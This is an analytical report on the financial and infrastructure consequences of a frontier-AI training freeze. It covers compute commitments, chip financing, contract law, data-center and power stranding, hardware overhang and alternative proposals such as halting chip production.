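Anthropic's prospectus is the most detailed public source on such contracts, but published totals for its commitments vary widely. The lowest, $517 billion, came from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published while the company was still preparing to sell shares. Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion in signed deals and $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for extra TPU capacity from 2028. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases and reached $750 billion by adding chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

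Some of the confusion over Anthropic's compute commitments arose because its October prospectus left the total blank and gave only partial figures. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) lists $265.6 billion of purchase commitments on June 30, $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, and about $245 billion from later agreements. These add up to about $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the sum is unreliable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10. At the end of 2025, the purchase commitments and unstarted leases together came to about $105 billion.

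Some of these payments depend on Anthropic's usage. The table combines terms from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Reported ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Google's serious breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Amazon's serious breach |
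| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To mid-2033 | Microsoft's serious breach, or capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, extra TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery and deployment; outside the $900.9 billion |

The first three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. The Google and Amazon contracts contain a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay any shortfall. If it used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, for example, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists a larger sum, $441.7 billion, as non-cancelable. Anthropic's chip lease with Broadcom may explain most of the difference, since adding its $125.2 billion of rent to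 the three minimums gives $401 billion. Anthropic therefore probably has to pay between a third and a half of the total whether or not it uses the capacity.

The SpaceX deal is the most flexible, although it is much larger now than when it began with the Colossus 1 lease in May. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, so a 90-day notice period would cost it about $9 billion.

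### The Broadcom lease

Under the lease, Anthropic rents TPUs for five years and places them in data centers that other companies run. Broadcom also lends it part of the rent. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that the loan could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes (promises to repay) in place of its quarterly rent, so Anthropic never receives the money as cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion at once at 9%, it would owe about $66 billion after five years.

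A missed payment could quickly lead to a much larger shortfall, because certain defaults would make a large part of the lease payments due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to cover them. Broadcom would then be short of both rent and loan repayments from the company it expects to be its largest computing customer in 2027.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a financing of roughly $36 billion from outside lenders that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June. A separate company would borrow the money, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. It would issue about $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, and Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for the benefit of most of the senior lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for only 70% of the debt, the shortfall would be about $10.7 billion. Junior lenders would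 normally lose their $4.5 billion first, and Broadcom and the senior lenders would share the remaining $6.2 billion.

### How long could Anthropic keep paying?

Anthropic could probably pay its bills easily through the first year of a freeze. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and on that date it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*), of which about $79 billion went to the company.

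The years after the first 12 months look harder. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030. After the first 12 months, $381 billion of that remains, spread over three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year. If a freeze held revenue at that level, compute alone would cost $49 billion a year more than Anthropic's revenue, before staff costs. Without the entire SpaceX contract, compute would still cost about $80 billion a year, which is more than revenue.

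Anthropic's cash could cover a gap of that size for several years. But its revenue could also fall, because many customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, as of June, customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Dario Amodei has said that the company plans its capacity around a slow-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, but a law that stopped it from releasing better models could push sales below even that case.

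Some of Anthropic's financing would also become harder to get. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion as the companies reach targets for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon's offer expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing.

### OpenAI and its suppliers

OpenAI has committed to far more computing capacity than it now has. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its agreements with Broadcom and AMD alone cover 16 gigawatts of chips. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts, but that total uses face values and includes some spending caps, so OpenAI may end up paying much less.

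| Supplier | OpenAI's contracts |
|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion |
| Amazon | About $138 billion |
| Others | About $42 billion |

The figure in Amazon's row is its $248 billion from the two labs minus Anthropic's $110 billion. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would still owe in a freeze.

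Microsoft and Amazon have enough other business to keep paying rent on their data centers if OpenAI failed to pay them. Oracle is more exposed. Its OpenAI contract is worth about $60 billion a year over roughly five years, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in fiscal 2025. To provide the capacity, Oracle has signed data-center leases that mostly run for 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle would owe rent for another decade or more.

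### How losses would spread

Without a take-or-pay contract, a developer that stopped its research could return the computers, and the cloud company would lose income almost immediately. With such a contract, the developer bears the loss for as long as it can pay. If the developer runs out of money, or persuades its suppliers that it soon will, the loss passes to the cloud company, then to the building's owner and finally to the lender.

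Each of these companies has some protection. Suppose a cloud company rents a building for $100 million a year. The owner spends $20 million on running costs and $60 million on loan payments, and keeps the remaining $20 million.

| Cut in rent | Left for the owner | Paid to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $60 million |
| 20% | Nothing | $60 million |
| 50% | Nothing | $30 million |

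The lender loses nothing until the rent falls by more than 20%. Lenders would feel safer still if the tenant were a company like Microsoft, which would have to pay the rent even if the AI developer using the building didn't pay.

Chip suppliers have complicated this chain by guaranteeing some of the payments. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's leases in Ohio, for example, would move part of a landlord's loss to Nvidia. Such guarantees protect lenders, but they mean a supplier could lose orders and have to pay its customers' bills in the same year.

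### Would a ban excuse payment?

A developer might argue that it shouldn't have to pay for computers it can no longer legally use for research. The reported grounds for ending Anthropic's three main cloud contracts don't include a change in the law. The full contracts might include one, but they aren't among the exhibits Rijo lists, and Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish.

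Courts would look first for a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events such as war, floods or government orders prevent it from performing. New York law governs many large US contracts, and the state's courts read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court refused to excuse a roller-rink operator that could no longer buy the insurance its lease required, partly because the clause didn't mention being unable to get insurance.

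A broader clause can help a tenant. During the pandemic, Illinois closed restaurant dining rooms, and Hitz Restaurant Group stopped paying rent. Its lease excused either side from obligations that government orders hindered it from meeting. A bankruptcy judge ruled in 2020 that the clause applied, but still made the restaurant pay 25% of its rent because it could have used about a quarter of its space to prepare takeout.

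Under that reasoning, a judge might excuse none of a developer's rent in a scope B freeze, because the developer could lawfully use all its chips to serve customers. Weak demand or low prices would rarely count as a legal excuse. A law that withdrew existing models from service would give developers a much stronger case, since they might have no lawful use for the computers.

Some contracts also contain a change-in-law clause, which determines who bears the cost of a new rule. A developer with such a clause could bargain for lower payments even if its right to cancel were doubtful, because a long court case would be expensive for both sides.

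### Which projects would stop first?

An owner deciding whether to finish a data center should ignore money already spent and compare the value of the finished site with what it still has to spend. Suppose a site costs $10 billion for the building and power equipment and $25 billion for chips, and a freeze cuts its finished value by 30%, from $40 billion to $28 billion.

| Stage | Already spent | Still to spend | Value when finished | Best choice |
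|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | $35 billion | Nothing | $28 billion | Keep running |
| Building finished, no chips ordered | $10 billion | $25 billion | $28 billion | Finish |
| Announced, not started | Nothing | $35 billion | $28 billion | Cancel |

The operating site is still a bad investment, because its owner spent $35 billion on it and it is now worth $28 billion. If the freeze cut values by 40% instead, the finished site would be worth $24 billion and the owner would leave the new building empty.

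Anthropic's strategy makes empty buildings more likely. It aims to secure data-center space early and spend the larger sum on chips later. If a freeze began after it had committed to a building but not to the chips, it would still owe rent. Unlike projects that a company has only announced, the $321.4 billion of leases that begin between 2026 and 2028 are contracts Anthropic has already signed.

Construction delays could let Anthropic cancel some of its commitments. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some computing capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Anthropic would probably wait for late capacity during a shortage, but might be glad to cancel it during a freeze.

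Companies held back early-stage projects first during a smaller scare in April 2025, when new US tariffs raised doubts about demand. Microsoft said it was slowing or pausing some early-stage data centers, and Amazon paused some talks about leasing space (Jackson, 2025, *Amazon and NVIDIA Will Not Stop Building AI Data Centres, Execs Say*). Amazon said its expansion plans hadn't fundamentally changed.

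Many announced projects may never open even without a freeze. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, whether or not they used it. Requests for power in its area then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had presumably filed some of those requests in several places at once, or without a customer. A freeze would end many such projects, so the drop in announced projects would overstate how much construction was lost.

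### Power plants outlast chips

Power projects take years to build and decades to pay off. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, equal to four years of production at its target rate. In 2024, Constellation Energy agreed to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after Microsoft promised to buy its power for 20 years. The reactor was originally due to reopen by 2028. New transmission lines can take even longer because they need approval from many landowners and local governments.

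Some of Anthropic's power and data-center agreements also last 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub, while its Broadcom chip leases last five, so one power contract could span four generations of chips. The agreements include yearly price increases, and Anthropic must pay uncapped fuel costs. An idle site would burn less fuel, but the fixed payments would continue. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power contract.

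A developer in trouble might still keep paying for power, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt used all year costs about $530 million. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion was about $8.6 billion for each gigawatt it had at the end of 2025, about 16 times the cost of the electricity.

Power companies can also sell their electricity to other buyers if their plants are connected to the grid. In the winter of 2000 to 2001, when power was scarce in the western United States, aluminum smelters in the Pacific Northwest shut down and resold their contracted electricity at a large profit. The reactor at Three Mile Island would have many possible buyers, although they might pay less than Microsoft had agreed to.

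Anthropic plans to use dedicated gas plants at some of its sites. A plant with no grid connection could sell power only to whoever used the data center next. Its owner could try to sell the turbines, which would attract other buyers as long as new turbines had a waiting list of several years. The foundations, pipes and buildings would be worth much less.

Households could bear some of the cost of a power plant connected to the grid. For Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants with a total capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta's power contract lasts 15 years, but such plants can run for 30 or more. If Meta left when the contract ended, Entergy would have to find other buyers or ask its remaining customers to cover the cost.

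### A remote campus and a city site

Hyperion also shows how a large campus can depend on one tenant. Meta sold most of it to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and rents it back under a lease with an initial term of only four years. To reassure lenders, Meta promised that if it left during the first 16 years, it would cover part of any fall in the property's value. Lenders therefore rely on Meta's finances more than on the rental market in rural Louisiana.

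A data center in Northern Virginia would be easier to rent again than one at a remote site. Less than 1% of the space in Northern Virginia was vacant in 2025, and the region's fiber connections and nearby customers make it useful for ordinary cloud services as well as AI. A remote site can still run long agent tasks, but few companies could rent a campus of several gigawatts, and in a freeze those few might already have spare capacity. The owner would probably have to divide the campus among smaller tenants, add backup power or accept a much lower rent.

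### The telecom collapse

The closest precedent for a sudden loss of confidence in this kind of construction is the telecom collapse of 2001. In the late 1990s telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. The researcher Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was only about doubling each year, which was not nearly fast enough to fill the cables.

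Lenders lost heavily. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, and most of its bondholders eventually recovered around 36 cents on the dollar. Accounting fraud, as well as unused fiber, contributed to WorldCom's losses.

Equipment makers lost loans as well as sales, because they had lent customers the money to buy their products. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised about $8 billion of such financing. One of its borrowers, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 owing it more than $700 million. Lucent's annual revenue fell from $21.3 billion in fiscal 2001 to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2003. Broadcom's $42 billion loan to Anthropic is a similar but larger arrangement, equal to more than a third of the AI chip revenue Broadcom projects for fiscal 2027.

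An AI freeze would begin from a better position than the telecom collapse in one respect, because AI developers have been short of computing capacity for much of 2026. Telecom companies had built far ahead of their customers, and by most estimates were using less than 5% of their fiber after the collapse.

The unused fiber kept most of its physical value because it could stay in the ground for decades, and better equipment at each end let the same strands carry far more data. Investors who bought bankrupt networks cheaply could wait for demand, and much of the fiber later carried online video and cloud services.

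Chips lose value much faster than fiber. If new chips provided 40% more computing per dollar each year, a chip that sat unused for three years would be worth at most 36% of its original price, and after five years at most 19%, even if it still worked perfectly. Its owner would do better to rent it out cheaply right away, so a freeze would be more likely to produce very cheap computing than warehouses of unused chips. The buildings, substations and power plants are more like fiber, because a new owner could buy them at a discount and install newer chips years later.

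## What does the industry's exposure mean for the case for a training-only pause?

People cite the industry's exposure both for and against a training-only pause. Some argue that the industry could afford one because customers would still use most chips to run existing models. Others think too much money now depends on better models for a pause to win support or last. Another objection is that a pause would achieve too little, because chipmakers would keep adding capacity for later training and programmers would keep getting more out of existing models.

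### Could the industry afford a pause?

Several analysts argued in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower model development, that the chip industry would cope. The research firm Bernstein told investors not to worry too much, because demand for AI chips came more from inference and exceeded what suppliers could meet, according to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). Chip-industry sources quoted in Liu's *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (2026) expected demand to keep rising.

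A slower pace might even help the companies that buy chips. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, said in remarks carried by the Chinese news service 财联社 that it could shift money from research toward earning revenue from existing models. The analyst Gil Luria, in his interview with Roytburg, compared the situation to Amazon's after the pandemic, when the company built fewer warehouses, kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged.

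Amodei told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that people were using only 5% to 10% of AI's potential value, according to *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026). If he meant the potential of existing models, their value to users could grow 10- to 20-fold without any new training. But some of that potential may depend on better models. Amodei also sells AI, so he has an interest in a high estimate.

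The best reply to this optimism is that these analysts were discussing a slowdown. Bernstein reassured investors partly by distinguishing a slowdown from a pause, and Leung assumed that new capabilities would arrive only a little later. Neither prediction covers a scope B freeze, which would end all frontier R&D. Inference could still keep most existing chips busy under such a freeze, but chip sellers would lose a larger share of their business than the share of existing chips left idle.

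### Would investors and builders resist?

Investors have paid for growth that a freeze would prevent. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo, said investors have priced AI shares for rapid model development as well as strong demand (樊, 2026, *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒*). Chip and AI hardware companies worldwide lost more than $500 billion of market value on September 14, according to the same report's preliminary count. Shares in Siemens Energy, which makes turbines for data centers, fell by more than 8%.

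Some data-center builders have little protection against a loss of confidence. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in October that companies other than hyperscalers accounted for nearly half of demand for data-center construction. These companies often can't borrow unless a hyperscaler promises to use the site for years, according to 李 in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, and the unsecured bonds of newer clouds such as CoreWeave were yielding almost 15%. A freeze would make such promises harder to get, giving these builders a strong reason to oppose it.

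In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz (2026) argues that the cost of stopping AI is growing exponentially. He writes that a halt in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars in venture capital. By early 2026 the seven largest US technology companies made up 34% of the S&P 500 share index, and AI investment had contributed 20% to 40% of US economic growth in 2025. He expects a halt now to cause a severe market correction and probably a recession. He concludes that governments should act soon, before stopping becomes politically impossible.

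A reader of the essay replied that it wasn't obvious how much the cost of a halt was increasing. The economy's exposure is large, based on the figures, but the cost could also fall if investors became less enthusiastic about AI for other reasons.

Much of the fall in share prices would reflect lower expected profits, while the chips and buildings would still work. That is the strongest argument against treating these losses as decisive. Some losses would also hurt workers, since bankruptcies and canceled construction cost people their jobs. But Chanana expected companies to buy more cybersecurity and AI-monitoring tools, and some hyperscalers could profit from building less. The industry would therefore probably be divided, with chipmakers and heavily indebted builders resisting a pause the most.

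### What chipmakers have said and done

Nvidia's best-known policy disputes in 2025 were about exports. The company criticized the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling them to China, as well as the Biden administration's limits on chip exports. Jensen Huang met Republican senators that December and spoke against the bill. Congress left it out of that year's defense legislation, though possibly for reasons other than Nvidia's opposition. Huang also opposed separate AI laws in each state.

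In August 2026, Huang said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but a few weeks later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he wants development to proceed "as fast as we can."

Jensen Huang said at Dreamforce on September 15, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026). He called safety an engineering problem and said companies could hold back any product they hadn't shown to be safe. But holding back a product wouldn't address the danger that worries many supporters of a freeze, because a model can cause harm during development, before anyone decides whether to release it.

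Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that Huang has also made his case in private, pressing Amodei about his warnings at the White House. This is direct advocacy, but it doesn't show that Nvidia or any other chipmaker has lobbied Congress against a training freeze.

President Trump already agreed with much of what Huang said. He called predictions that AI would take over the world a hoax and promised that nobody would stop the industry while he was in office. A freeze would therefore face strong political opposition in the United States even if chipmakers stayed silent.

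### Anthropic's conditions

AI developers have been more open to slowing down, but only if other developers do too. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit if developers had "the option to slow or temporarily pause" their most advanced work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

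Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. A lab that slows alone may lose customers to rivals that keep training.

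Amodei's September plan has the same limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to only one step on its own, which is giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Limits on the speed of progress would need agreement among companies and, in some cases, government help to overcome legal obstacles. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus the same way. In his summary, the company also told investors it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

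Anthropic's condition is easier to understand because the company would still owe much of what it has promised to pay for compute if it stopped improving its models while competitors continued.

By November, Amodei was rejecting a freeze more clearly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. His proposed legislation includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Anthropic now supports slower progress, but its June statement is poor evidence that it would back a scope B freeze.

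### Would computing power build up during a pause?

A training-only pause would leave chip factories running. Critics worry that this would create a hardware overhang, a buildup of computing capacity that could allow a sudden jump in training when the pause ends. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains the concern by imagining a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress that is then fully lifted. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers could soon train much larger models than they could before it.

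How much computing capacity builds up during a pause depends partly on how much chip demand comes from frontier training. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce demand for hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, and so slow investment in all of them. That is probably true of hardware, but frontier R&D used only about 18% to 27% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share is 20% and the installed base triples every year, capacity after three years without a freeze would be 27 times its starting level. If a scope B freeze removed only the frontier R&D, and the compute used for everything else kept tripling, capacity would still reach about 22 times its starting level.

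Other customers would also give chipmakers a reason to keep improving their products. Patel expects supply limits to last until 2028, and much of the new factory space that would ease them is due to open in 2028 and 2029. Chipmakers would probably finish factories that were nearly complete when a freeze began. Chanana warns that memory makers could have too much capacity if new factories add it faster than demand grows. Memory would then be cheap, making large training clusters easier to build after the freeze.

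Some of this capacity would be less useful for training. Buyers who only serve models might choose chips with more memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, or chips that can't train large models at all. But most AI chips can do both training and inference, so a shift toward inference would reduce the overhang without removing it.

The table shows how the growth of other work affects both chip orders and the later overhang. The assumed scope B freeze lasts three years and idles 20% of a base that would otherwise have tripled each year. Capacity after three years is 0.8h³ times its starting level, where h is the factor by which other work grows each year.

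| Yearly growth of other work | Fall in first-year chip orders | Capacity after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 30% | 22 times the start |
| Doubles | 70% | 6.4 times the start |
| Grows by 25% | 100% | 1.6 times the start |

The more inference demand sustains chipmakers during a freeze, the less economic harm the freeze does and the larger the hardware overhang it leaves. A supporter of a freeze therefore can't consistently promise both that chip sales would hold up and that hardware would stop advancing.

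### Would developers catch up at once?

Even with enough chips, developers might not catch up immediately after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a lab resumes training and soon reaches the level it would have reached without a pause. In the other, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves it two years behind. According to the article, the truth is probably somewhere in between.

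Developers might not catch up immediately after a pause, partly because they would have missed the experience of intermediate training runs. A run of 10^28 operations would probably go better if the developer had completed a run of 10^27 operations a year earlier. Developers also use revenue and better AI tools from each generation of models to build the next. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that some of this work has to happen in order, so a large stock of chips can't speed up every step.

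Heninger looked for similar overhangs in other technologies and found none. That is some evidence against a sudden jump, but AI may be different. A reader replied on AI Impacts' blog that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The scope of the freeze matters more than people in this debate often suggest. Scope A would forbid only the largest final runs, so researchers could keep improving their methods. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, each operation would achieve 27 times as much after three years. Scope A would also idle only about 4% of a computing base that would otherwise triple every year. Chips and methods together would therefore allow about 700 times as much effective training after three years, compared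 with 729 times without a freeze. Under scope B, the figure would be only about 22 times if methods didn't improve at all, but it would be higher in practice because some improvement would continue outside the frontier labs.

A pause would still have value if developers caught up quickly afterward, because it could delay dangerous systems they would otherwise have built in the meantime. Amodei opposes a pause, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He argues that this wasn't true in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. A jump after the pause would do the most harm if it left researchers less time to study the most capable models than steady progress would have.

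### A halt on chip production instead

Knaan Harpaz thinks a training-only pause is too weak and proposes stopping the production and sale of new AI accelerators for training clusters. Governments would enforce the halt through agreements with chip manufacturers and export controls on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Existing chips could stay in use.

Part of his case is that limits on a few frontier labs would give only temporary protection. He cites estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by three to 15 months, and points out that users can cheaply remove their safety training. A shortage of new chips, by contrast, would also slow the companies trailing those labs.

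He also argues that governments can't verify limits on training, and a freeze is indeed harder to check when the same chips are used for training and serving. A leading chip factory is much easier to find, since it costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build.

A training freeze would make existing chips cheaper to rent, but a halt on chip production would make them scarcer and more expensive. Owners of finished data centers could profit from a halt while chip designers and foundries lost most of their AI sales. An exemption for chips that serve models would be hard to enforce because buyers could later use many of them for training. Knaan Harpaz accepts that the full cost, including disruption to science and medicine, would be in the trillions of dollars.

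The main weakness of a production halt is that developers could keep training on the chips they already have. If a developer could connect 1 million H100s, they could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about seven weeks at the utilization assumed earlier. That run would use about 50 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. A production halt would limit future runs but still allow very large ones, so it would work better alongside a training freeze than in place of one.

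### Progress without new training

Some supporters of limits on computing think such limits would still leave a lot of room for progress. A programmer can improve an AI system by writing better instructions, giving it useful tools or changing the software that lets it act as an agent. None of this changes the model's parameters, and much of it is ordinary text and code.

An early example is SWE-agent, software that Princeton researchers introduced in 2024 to help language models find and edit files in a programming project. GPT-4 Turbo solved about 12% of the problems in a software-engineering benchmark with SWE-agent, compared with about 1% when researchers just gave it relevant files and asked for a solution.

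Reliable tests can also improve a model's performance by picking out the correct result from several attempts. If a model succeeds on half of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, it has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 94% chance in four. The extra attempts require more inference, so this kind of progress would help use the chips that a freeze took away from research.

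The best reply is that these methods have limits. Tests can check a lot of code, but they can't reliably judge a business strategy or a novel. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, more attempts won't help. The largest gains may also come early, while agent software is still crude. A freeze could still prevent the larger advances that need a new model, but lawmakers shouldn't assume that AI would stop improving when it began.

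Knaan Harpaz concedes a similar weakness in his own proposal. He writes that if models keep improving by using more inference time on ordinary hardware, progress may depend on something a moratorium can't control.

### Ways to reduce the losses

A limit that loosens gradually has more support than any other measure. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on training that rises over time, and Knaan Harpaz would lift a hardware moratorium in steps. Under either approach, suppliers would know roughly when demand might return, and a sudden jump would be less likely. For example, if capacity grew 22-fold during a three-year freeze and the limit on the largest runs then tripled each year, those runs would take almost three years to grow 22-fold.

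A rising ceiling works only if it lasts. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit could end suddenly, including a court ruling, a change of government policy or fear that another country was pulling ahead. Large losses for the chip industry would make repeal more likely, so reducing them could also help a freeze last.

Advance notice of a freeze would have mixed effects. Once its right to cancel took effect, Anthropic could use three months' warning to end its flexible leases before the freeze began. But developers would have a reason to rush through one last large training run, and customers might stop ordering chips as soon as the freeze was announced.

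A government could also rent the idle chips for public research. At $2 an hour, renting the 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the low end of the scope B estimate would cost about $49 billion a year. Knaan Harpaz argues that existing computing capacity is enough for years of safety research, so safety researchers could use some of the idle chips. But much of that research involves training models, so the law would have to specify which experiments it allowed.
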